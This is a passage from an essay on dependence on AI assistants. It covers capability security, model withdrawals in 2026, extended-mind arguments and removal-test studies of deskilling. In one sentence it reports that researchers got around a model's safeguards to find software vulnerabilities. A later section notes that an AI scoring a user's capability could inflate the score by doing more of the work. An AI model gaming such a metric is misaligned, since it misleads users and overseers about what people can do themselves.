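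Qizilbash agrees that a theory needs to distinguish having volunteers from having no help. He adds that the capability approach can also distinguish volunteers from servants, without borrowing the republican definition of freedom. Suppose A can respect herself only if she does not depend on volunteers. With servants she has two capabilities, to move about and to respect herself, but with volunteers she has only the first. Sen often mentions self-respect as a valuable functioning, and Nussbaum's list includes the social bases of self-respect.

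Qizilbash's account works only where dependence damages self-respect. If A is happy to accept her neighbours' help, her two situations are the same on this account, although the neighbours could still stop coming. The account fits AI even less well. Marta may find it embarrassing to ask a cousin for help every month, but she has nobody to flatter at a company with millions of customers, and asking software for help may not embarrass her. Her access could be insecure even if depending on the software does not damage her self-respect. Capability security, which Nussbaum illustrated with Vasanti's two loans, describes the problem better.

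Sen's description of the present also seems right. Marta can contest this month's notice with a hosted assistant and could not without it. Saying that she lacks the capability because the company might close her account would treat her like a trader who never had a phone. It is clearer to say that she has the capability and then ask who could end it, and on what terms.

### Two withdrawals in 2026

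On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown with a script that sent the model the word "hi" about once a minute. Just before 6.58 pm Pacific time he got a friendly reply, and a minute later he got an error message that directed him to another model, Opus 4.8.

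The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, though not on quite the same terms. Anthropic had trained a new automated filter to block the technique that had worried the government, and it acknowledged that the filter would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. Opus 4.8 would handle any blocked request. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to pay with usage credits. Android Authority (2026) reported that Anthropic moved this date to 12 July after a backlash online.

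Anthropic was obeying a government order, unlike Pettit's potentate, who acts on a whim. The difference mattered little to a user at 6:59, but it matters for deciding who had the power. Republican theorists call domination by private people or groups *dominium* and domination by the state *imperium*. The government gave the order because researchers at Amazon had got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

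Whether the government's power was free of domination depends on whether it had to consider users' interests and whether they could contest its decision, so a good reason for the decision would not settle the question. American users could at least vote and lobby, but a shopkeeper in another country could do neither, even though the order was aimed at people like her. The later dispute about credits, which won customers five days, is a small example of the collective influence they can have over a company.

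The other case concerns Cursor, a coding tool through which programmers can use models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said the company intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November 2026, eleven weeks away, the longest notice the contract provided for. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* adds that Cursor would receive no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

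The practical effect may be small. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's traffic and that the companies were talking. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* says programmers could get around the shutoff by connecting Cursor to OpenAI with their own access key or by going through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. But Truell also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure", and OpenAI had kept the right to choose its customers. The programmers had broken no terms themselves. They got eleven weeks' notice only because two companies had agreed on it, and neither company needed the programmers' consent to end the arrangement.

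### Hosted, contracted and local models

All these users relied on *hosted* models, which run on computers that a company controls. Terms can vary considerably, and users can also choose an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a suitable computer can download a copy and run it at home.

| Arrangement | Who could end Marta's access | What protects her |
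|---|---|---|
| Hosted, and the company may close any account | The company or a government | The company's wish to keep customers |
| Hosted, with a notice period in her contract | The company after the notice period, or a government | Time to find another assistant |
| Hosted, with a legal duty to supply her | The company, but only for reasons the law allows, or a government that changes the law | A complaint that a regulator or court can enforce |
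| Open-weight model on her own computer | Nobody from a distance, though the state could ban its use or seize the machine | Her own copy |

Of these, a hosted subscription that the company can end at any time is most like a favour. It differs from the potentate's generosity because Marta pays and the company gains by keeping her. But the company's interest is in its customers generally, so it may drop her language, without ill will towards anyone, if the language has few speakers and costs more to support than it brings in.

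With a local copy, Marta owns her software the way people used to. Matilda Carter (2025), in *Relational equality for extended minds*, describes a time when people bought a complete program, kept their files on their own machines and needed nothing more from the seller. Carter contrasts this with today's subscriptions and cloud storage, where access depends on the user's ability to keep paying and on the company's financial health. Owning a device does not always remove this dependence. In April 2025, Carter notes, LG announced that it was closing the update service for all its phones, and owners who missed the deadline risked losing access to default applications and security upgrades.

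A local model would have similar weaknesses. Nobody can switch it off remotely, but it will lack next year's tax rules unless someone supplies the new text, and it may write worse objections than a hosted model that needs far more computing power. Marta would also need someone to install it. If a nephew does this and she cannot repair it herself, she depends on him instead of the company, and he can withdraw his help whenever he likes. For a person with few technical skills, a hosted service with enforceable rights could be more secure than a machine of her own.

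Marta could also reduce everyone's power over her by having more than one assistant. Pettit accepts that independence of favour comes in degrees, depending on how hard it is for others to impose their will. A company that can shut down one of her two assistants has less power over her than one that runs her only assistant. In June, for example, Fable 5's users still had Opus 4.8. A second assistant protects her less if both rely on the same supplier, or if one government can stop both.

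### The electricity objection

Someone might object that all combined capabilities depend on other people. The man with glasses needed an optician, Max needs electricity to charge his Brailliant, and Marta needs a post office. If people had only the capabilities that nobody else's decisions could take away, they would have none.

Neither Pettit nor Nussbaum requires that much. Qizilbash quotes Pettit's later denial that republican freedom calls for a "solipsistic sort of independence" from society. Pettit objects only to dependence that puts one person at the mercy of another's will. Nussbaum goes further, because she thinks that everyone depends on others unequally at some stages of life, some people throughout, and that a theory of justice should begin from this fact. But she warns that talk about a disabled person's need for care can be a ruse that hides the possibility that she could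 manage independently if public spaces were better designed. Talk about Marta's need for an assistant could likewise hide the possibility that she could manage without one if the tax office wrote its letters in plain language.

In many countries, an electricity supplier may not cut off a customer at will. It must give notice and have a recognised reason, such as an unpaid bill, and the customer can complain to a regulator. Whether the supplier trusts the customer should not matter. OpenAI's decision about Cursor rested on distrust of the new owner, which is an ordinary reason for ending a contract between two companies but would be a strange reason for disconnecting a factory. The comparison with electricity therefore shows that dependence on an AI company would be less harmful if the company faced similar limits, not that such dependence is already harmless.

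AI models differ from electricity in two ways that complicate the comparison. Electricity stays the same from year to year, but a company can keep Marta's account open and replace the model behind it with one that refuses to help with tax disputes. A right to be connected would not help her then, so she would also need some protection against large changes in the service. There may also be urgent reasons to suspend a model that don't apply to a power supply, such as the discovery that criminals can use the model to break into other people's systems. Requiring months of notice in every case would therefore be reckless, but users could still have a right to be told the reason, to recover their records and to challenge a long suspension.

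### Whether withdrawal is an assault

The extended mind thesis suggests that taking away a tool might sometimes be worse than cutting off a supply. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes Chalmers as writing in 2023 that if the thesis is right, stealing someone's smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, develop the idea into an argument. (This is J. Adam Carter, not Matilda Carter.)

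1. Intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties is personal assault.
2. External devices can partly constitute a person's mental faculties if they are suitably integrated with the rest of her thinking.
3. So intentionally compromising such a device is plausibly personal assault.

Carter and Palermos support their opening premise with a UK legal precedent that bodily injury can include injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". They also discuss Neil Harbisson, an artist born able to see only in black and white, who wears a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them tried to pull it off. If the officers had damaged the device so that it scrambled the colours he hears, without otherwise harming him, Carter and Palermos think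 that calling this mere damage to property would show a prejudice in favour of biology.

Under their test of integration, unlike Clark's, a device is part of someone's thinking if the two continuously influence each other through feedback loops. Phone numbers stored on a SIM card do not qualify, since the card only holds them until she looks. Marta's checked list of forty official terms is therefore outside her mind, although it did well under Clark's conditions. Her back-and-forth work on a draft is more plausibly part of her mind.

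Carter and Palermos show how a jury might use the test by describing two people whose laptops a hacker disables with the same malicious software. One laptop is new, while the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around his habits of thought. Carter and Palermos conclude that only the owner of the older laptop has suffered an assault. One objection is that laptops, unlike arms, are replaceable. They answer that a bionic limb might one day be just as replaceable, and cutting one off would still be assault. But they concede that people can now replace hardware and restore its software from a backup, so their concern shifts to attacks on backups and online accounts. They suggest that companies such as Google and Apple may owe users more than the law has recognised.

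This argument is difficult to extend to an ordinary withdrawal. Carter and Palermos discuss intentional harm, and Anthropic did not suspend Fable 5 to harm its users. The hacker also damaged something that belonged to the victim, whereas a company that ends a service stops supplying something of its own. Fable 5 had also been available for three days, so even its keenest users were more like the owner of the new laptop. The argument would fit much better if a company deliberately destroyed the record of Marta's corrections and preferences from years of work. That record is like the two years of settings, and another company's assistant could not restore it.

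Even there, the word "assault" probably adds nothing. Ruiz Rivera (2026), in *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition*, argues that calling the damage an assault is either only a change of terminology that follows from the extended mind thesis, or relies on the mistaken idea that people's moral right against assault protects them more strongly than their right against property damage. Burning down Marta's shop is property damage, but it wrongs her far more than a light shove, which is an assault. Ruiz Rivera also argues that the extended mind framework cannot reliably support legal protections. We can therefore judge how badly a company has treated Marta by what she lost, without first deciding where her mind ends.

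### Equality between users and companies

Matilda Carter gives a better account of the wrong, because half of it does not require the extended mind thesis. As a *relational egalitarian*, she understands equality as a matter of how people stand towards one another, and so objects above all to domination and oppression. She argues that everybody has an interest in surroundings that support the thinking they use to pursue what they value. The last condition matters because a tool can support someone's memory without supporting anything they care about. Carter's life went worse for a while after she smashed the smartwatch that reminded her of appointments, but very little changed when the social network Bebo closed and she lost her teenage posts.

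If a tool does become part of someone's mind, Carter thinks the person has a further interest in *extended mental authenticity*, which means that her mind, including the parts outside her head, should contain nothing she would deeply repudiate on reflection. This interest covers tampering as well as removal. If the assistant were part of Marta's mind, an update that made it turn every polite request into an accusation could violate this interest, even though the assistant kept working perfectly.

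Carter regards both as core interests, as important as physical security, and concludes that compensating users for a withdrawn service may not be enough to make the relationship just. Marta's case gives this some support, because refunding her subscription would not get an objection to the tax office before the deadline. But the strength of an interest does not determine who has to protect it, or for how long. People have a strong interest in food, for example, but a baker may still retire. The duty to Marta may fall mainly on the tax office or the state, which could provide a translator when a company leaves the market.

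Carter also considers whether the public should own the servers, so that democratic control offsets the power of the companies. Public ownership would help if a company wanted to drop an unprofitable language, but it would help less against an order like the one that stopped Fable 5, because that came from an elected government. If the servers were abroad, Marta would depend on officials she couldn't vote out.

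## What users can do when the tool is removed

If Marta's assistant went offline for a month, she would have to deal with the tax office on her own. She might manage as well as she did before she had the assistant. She might also do better, because she has picked up some official vocabulary, or worse, because she is out of practice. Researchers study this by taking AI tools away from people who have been using them.

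### How a removal test works

In a removal test, one group uses a tool for a while and then takes a test without it. A second group, which never has the tool, takes the same test. Ideally, the researchers decide by lot who goes into which group, so that the groups differ only in whether they used the tool. If they also test the first group with the tool, they can calculate two quantities:

uplift = score with the tool − score without it, for the same people at the same time

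erosion = unaided score of people who never had the tool − unaided score of people who used it

Suppose a traders' association tests its members on twenty official letters, then gives half the members, randomly chosen, an AI assistant for a year. The table shows how many letters the average member handles correctly.

| Group | Start, no assistant | End, with assistant | End, no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
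| Had the assistant | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Never had it | 6 | Not tested | 11 |

These results are easy to misread without the second row. The fall from 18 to 8 is only the uplift, which any useful tool produces. The short-sighted man's reading also gets much worse when he takes off his glasses, although they have done his eyes no harm. The rise from 6 to 8 suggests that the assistant taught its users something, but members who worked through their letters alone reached 11. The assistant's users therefore ended up three letters worse off than they would have been without it. A comparison group also guards against blaming the tool for other changes. If the tax office had started writing harder letters that year, both groups would have done worse.

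The people in this example missed out on a skill they would otherwise have gained, rather than losing one they already had. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates people whose ability in a field is largely formed from people still forming it, and the same person can be in both positions. Marta is an established bookkeeper but is still forming her command of the official language. Experiments with learners mostly measure missed learning, so researchers need to study experienced people to see whether established skills decline, as Nussbaum's remark about unused capabilities would suggest.

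AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but Fan points out that these show what people asked for and received, not what they could do alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, makes the related point that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even when one uses it instead of practising and the other uses it to practise better.

### With and without glasses

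Long before AI assistants existed, disability statisticians had to decide whether to assess people with or without their aids. The World Health Organization's *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (2001) covers both. *Capacity* is what a person can do in a standard environment, and assessors normally rate it without devices or personal help. *Performance* is what a person does in their own surroundings, with whatever help they have there. Capacity is close to unaided ability, but performance matches assisted ability less closely because it concerns what a person does rather than what they could do.

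The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, which writes questions for national censuses under the United Nations Statistical Commission, treats some aids differently from others. In its short set of six questions, it asks whether people have difficulty seeing "even if wearing glasses", and it makes the same allowance for hearing aids. It mentions no aid when it asks about walking or climbing steps. In a longer set, it asks people who use a walking aid about walking 100 metres without it, and then with it. The difference makes some sense, since glasses often remove the difficulty, whereas a walking stick rarely does and a wheelchair is of little use on stairs.

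A census could ask whether people have difficulty with official letters when they use an AI assistant, or when they don't. An ombudsman would want to know how many have difficulty even with an assistant, because those people cannot defend themselves against a wrong bill. An education ministry planning evening classes would need to know how many have difficulty without one.

A removal test therefore measures *location*, meaning whether an ability is a state of the person. It is an experimental version of imagining Marta at the counter without her phone. It doesn't measure whether she *possesses* the capability in ordinary life, when she has the phone. It doesn't measure *control* either, because we can't learn who else could switch off a tool from the fact that a researcher did so for an afternoon. And someone who scores poorly unaided can still deserve *credit* for what they achieved with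 the tool.

Even if the question is only where a capability is located, the result depends on what the test covers. A reading test would not measure Marta's bookkeeping or what she has learned about the assistant, such as its tendency to get deadlines wrong. Marta has that knowledge of the assistant herself, but she can use it only when the assistant is there.

### Practising with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how pupils performed once AI help was removed. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school took part in four ninety-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, another used a tutoring version that gave hints but withheld the answers,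 and a third had no AI.

During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor did 127% better. Everyone then took an exam without AI. The plain chatbot's users scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had it. The tutor's users did no better than pupils who had practised alone, as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports, but also no worse. Fan cautions that the lack of a deficit suggests but does not prove that a better design prevents the harm. The results do show that practice scores are a poor guide to unaided ability, since the tutor group's 127% advantage disappeared in the exam.

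*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in much shorter sessions. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given every problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do without AI.

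| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

The comparison in the first experiment was probably skewed. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, to exclude people who could not do fractions at all. But people with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. The final analysis included 185 of the 191 people assigned to AI but only 120 of the 163 assigned to work alone, so the group working alone had probably lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened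 everyone with an unaided test beforehand. A gap between the groups remained, but it shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is more reliable for fractions.

A person can skip a problem she is able to solve, just as Marta can pay a bill she is able to contest. Participants knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score. In each experiment, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in solved problems, and extra wrong answers account for the rest. So part of what the AI users lost may have been the willingness to try. Liu and colleagues regard this as a serious loss in itself, because people learn by persisting with hard problems. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring. Still, someone who gave up on fraction problems that didn't affect her pay might persist if she had a tax bill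 to dispute.

These participants took the test immediately, so the experiments cannot show how long the effect lasts. Barcaui (2025), whose experiment Fan reviews, gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways.

### Programmers who delegate

Working adults can also learn less when they use AI assistance. Fan reports that Shen and Tamkin (2026) had professional software engineers complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster. The difference in scores was about 0.74 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. That is large by the usual conventions, but the sample was small. Shen and Tamkin also analyzed recordings of the engineers'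 screens and found that those who stayed engaged with the problem tended to learn the library, while those who delegated to the assistant tended not to.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who had AI with 26 who did not. On one task, the students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average, nearly twice as long as the others. They also scored higher on a quiz about the material, both immediately after the session and later. The first time, 85% of them could accurately recall a line of code from their own submission, compared with 48% of the AI users. The second time, 41% of the AI users could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

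This last measure, recall, is striking, but it bears more directly on whether the submission was the students' own work than on whether they had learned to program. People remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they accepted, but a programmer who has forgotten every line of an old program may still be able to write a new one. Similarly, Marta might forget the wording of her objection within a week and still know exactly why the tax office was wrong.

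Much larger datasets point in the same direction but provide weaker evidence about causes. Fan describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could solve for them. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. This is roughly what we would expect if students used AI wherever nobody stopped them and learned less as a result. FutureEd notes that the working paper, released in June 2026, has not been peer reviewed.

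The study of competitive programmers followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern of practice that suggests reliance on AI. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who also appeared on the team lists of two major competitions. Among recent users who reached one of these competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. One explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practising, leaving those who use it to practise better. But these users chose for themselves whether to rely on AI. Codeforces also does not enforce any ban on AI, so its own records are an imperfect measure of what users can do alone.

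### Learners who lose nothing

Some removal tests have found no loss, and some have found gains. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners learned to program with or without Codex, an early AI code generator. A day after the training ended, all of them wrote and modified programs without AI. On writing programs, the Codex group scored 61.3% and the other group 62.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On modifying programs, the Codex group scored 59.7% and the other group 59.3%. The comparison excludes topics on which a learner had completed less than half the training, so it covers only learners who had done a fair amount of the work on a topic.

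In an experiment with 211 people, which Fan also reviews, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised, unaided test by 0.27 SD. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were mainly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts. People who had it write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports on a six-week after-school programme in Edo State, Nigeria, in which secondary pupils used Microsoft Copilot to study English. The World Bank ran the programme and chose the participants at random. Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 SD higher on a final assessment than those outside it. But the assessment covered digital skills and knowledge of AI as well as English, and pupils would probably pick those up from using a chatbot.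 In English, the main concern, the gain was 0.23 SD.

The Nigerian and Turkish studies compared AI with different things, which helps explain why their results look contradictory. In the Turkish study, pupils without AI worked through the same problems in the same sessions. The Nigerian comparison group had no after-school programme, so the extra hours of study, as well as Copilot, may have contributed to the gain. The Turkish experiment suggests that answers from a chatbot are a poor replacement for practice, while the Nigerian one suggests that organised study with a chatbot is better than no additional study.

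The right comparison for Marta depends on what she would do without her assistant. If she would spend the evening working through the notice with a dictionary, she may learn less by using the assistant. But in the original story she would simply have paid the bill and learned very little official vocabulary.

How people use a tool also seems to matter. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI (77%). This fits the results from the engineers and from Contractor and Reyes, and suggests that Marta, who asks what each paragraph means, has less to fear from losing the tool than someone who only wants the finished letter.

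However, participants in all three studies chose how to use the tool, so differences in their results may partly reflect differences between the people. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who had access to AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the problems, far more than people who never had access. Having access without using it is unlikely to improve anyone's arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more determined, even though the groups had not differed significantly on the easy test at the start. The people who asked for hints may also have been somewhat more determined.

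Experiments that assign people to different kinds of help avoid this problem, but they are less common. Bastani and colleagues ran one with their two chatbots. In another, which Fan describes, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding to others with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts but never did the task for them. The participants improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

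### Doctors with decades of practice

The people in these experiments were mostly learning something new, but colonoscopy provides evidence about skills that people already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel, looking partly for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. AI tools can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

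Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021 and then used it on randomly chosen days. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had about 28 years of experience on average.

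Before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI and in 25.3% of examinations with it. The tool therefore appeared to add 2.9 percentage points to what the doctors could by then do without it, but their detection rate with it was still lower than before they had ever used it. If AI caused the entire 6-point drop in the unaided rate, that loss was larger than the gain from using the tool. However, the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could easily be chance.

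The study cannot establish whether the tool caused the fall in detection, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used it and other conditions changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list might have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors might have looked less carefully. Doctors at similar clinics without AI would have faced the same suspension, so a matching fall in their detection rate would have indicated that the tool was not the cause.

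The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They acknowledged that *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, might explain part of it. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season might have made a difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Replying to letters about their paper, Budzyń and two of his colleagues said that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

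In one of those letters, published under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that the doctors' skills may have been *reallocated*. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing every fold of the bowel. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. To preserve those skills, they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. The reallocation explanation is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

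Two longer studies found no decline. In one of them, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 examinations, matching patients examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. The result is encouraging, but an editorial about it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, warned that the study covered a single hospital and that some of the researchers had helped to develop the AI.

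*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct removal test in Norway. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

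| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but the benefit did not persist, although Pedersen and colleagues had expected it to. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

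These results make a large, general loss of skill less likely, but a smaller one is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The study again has no comparison group of doctors who never had AI, which matters most for the less experienced group. An average of about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors at that stage might normally have improved. If so, staying level would be the same kind of loss as the traders' in the invented example. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually.

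The evidence that AI erodes abilities is therefore stronger for people who get answers from it while they are learning than for experienced doctors who use it to help them look. None of these studies followed people like Marta, who use an assistant for years on a task they never learned to do alone. She can hardly lose the ability to read official letters, since she never had it, but she could lose her habit of checking figures, which she had before she started using the assistant.

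### Whether users can tell what they can do alone

A person who knows she depends on a tool can prepare for losing it, perhaps by keeping a list of terms or staying in touch with a cousin who reads well. But experiments suggest that people often don't know how much they depend on their tools.

The earliest of these experiments concern internet search. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some people to look up explanations online, such as how a zip works, and others to do without the internet. Those who had searched then rated themselves better than the others at explaining things in unrelated fields. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) found that people who answered general knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how well they would do on a later quiz without the internet.

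The extended mind thesis cannot excuse a wrong prediction about a quiz taken without the internet, because the prediction is wrong whether or not the internet is part of the mind. A defender of the thesis might still excuse a vague claim to be knowledgeable by arguing that the internet had become part of what the searchers knew.

AI users also misjudge how well they do *with* the tool. Fernandes and colleagues (*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, 2025) gave 246 people twenty logic problems from an American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. They scored about three points higher than an earlier population who had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues did not ask people how they would do alone, so this is a different mistake from the one Ward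 studied. Someone could make both, thinking that her letters are better than they are and that she could have written them herself.

The school experiment in Turkey comes closer to the second mistake. According to Knowledge at Wharton, pupils who had used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Their optimism is understandable because they had just got many problems right.

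*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows that such recent success can mislead people about their own ability. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, and then alone again. Their results with AI consistently overstated how well they did afterwards. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so this gap does not show that the help harmed anyone.

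Marta could test herself by trying to read one notice a month before she opens the assistant. If she writes down what she thinks the office wants and then compares it with the assistant's explanation, she will learn which words she still cannot read. She cannot learn this way how well she would read by now if she had never had the assistant.

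## Ways to count the ability an AI supplies

A monthly test would show Marta what she can do alone, but not how much that matters compared with what she can do with her assistant. The comparison matters more if the assistant's goal is to expand people's capabilities, as some researchers propose. To judge whether it is succeeding, the assistant has to estimate what Marta can do, and someone has to decide whether that estimate includes what the assistant does for her.

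An AI that assesses Marta also supplies much of the ability it assesses, so it can raise her score by doing more. How it helps also affects what she can do without it, because a finished letter gives her less practice than an explanation. The company that runs the AI decides what she pays and whether she can keep using it. Most assessors don't have this kind of influence over what they assess. When a census official records that an illiterate farmer has a wife who can read, the entry changes neither her ability to read nor his access to her help.

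A user's skill can suffer even when nobody acts in bad faith. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than her own. She gains skill by working alone and loses it by delegating. Depending on her initial skill and reliance, she ends up either highly skilled and working alone, or unskilled and delegating everything. A more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to delegating everything, and it lengthens the period in which delegating seems beneficial. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their equations to real learners, so the model shows only how this could happen. But it gives a reason to distrust early gains in assisted results, because they can appear even when the learner will end up worse off.

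### Marta's letters after a year

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Marta now knows enough of the official language to deal with routine letters. Of 100 official letters, she can handle 50 alone and 80 with the AI. After a year of delegating, she can handle 35 alone and still 80 with it. If the AI teaches her for that year instead, she can handle 65 alone and 85 with it. If she would have stayed at 50 without any AI, erosion is 15 letters after delegating and −15 after teaching, which is negative because she has gained skill.

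An AI, or anyone assessing it, could score these results in at least six ways:

- Count assisted ability in full.
- Count only unaided ability.
- Count uplift, which is assisted ability minus unaided ability.
- Give partial credit for the AI's help: unaided ability + α × uplift, where α is between 0 and 1.
- Weight by the probability *p* that Marta has access to the AI when she needs it: *p* × assisted ability + (1 − *p*) × unaided ability.
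- Report the two abilities separately and set a floor under the unaided one.

| Quantity | Now | After delegating | After teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted ability | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Unaided ability | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Uplift | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Partial credit, α = ½ | 65 | 57.5 | 75 |
| Weighted, *p* = 0.95 | 78.5 | 77.75 | 84 |
| Weighted, *p* = 0.7 | 71 | 66.5 | 79 |

Uplift is the only score in the table that is higher after delegating than after teaching. But Marta is an easy case, because teaching improves both of her abilities. Three other invented users are harder cases. Ruth is blind and uses an AI that describes pictures. Tomas is a joiner whose AI writes his spreadsheet formulas, which he has never wanted to learn to write himself. Lena is a school pupil who gets algebra answers from a chatbot. Her unaided score rises from 40 to 45 problems out of 100, but it would have reached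 60 if she had worked alone, so her erosion is 15. The table shows each user's score at the start and after a year.

| Quantity | Ruth | Tomas | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted ability | 90 → 95 | 90 → 90 | 90 → 90 |
| Unaided ability | 0 → 0 | 10 → 5 | 40 → 45 |
| Uplift | 90 → 95 | 80 → 85 | 50 → 45 |
| Partial credit, α = ½ | 45 → 47.5 | 50 → 47.5 | 65 → 67.5 |
| Weighted, *p* = 0.95 | 85.5 → 90.25 | 86 → 85.75 | 87.5 → 87.75 |
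| Weighted, *p* = 0.7 | 63 → 66.5 | 66 → 64.5 | 75 → 76.5 |

### Uplift as a target

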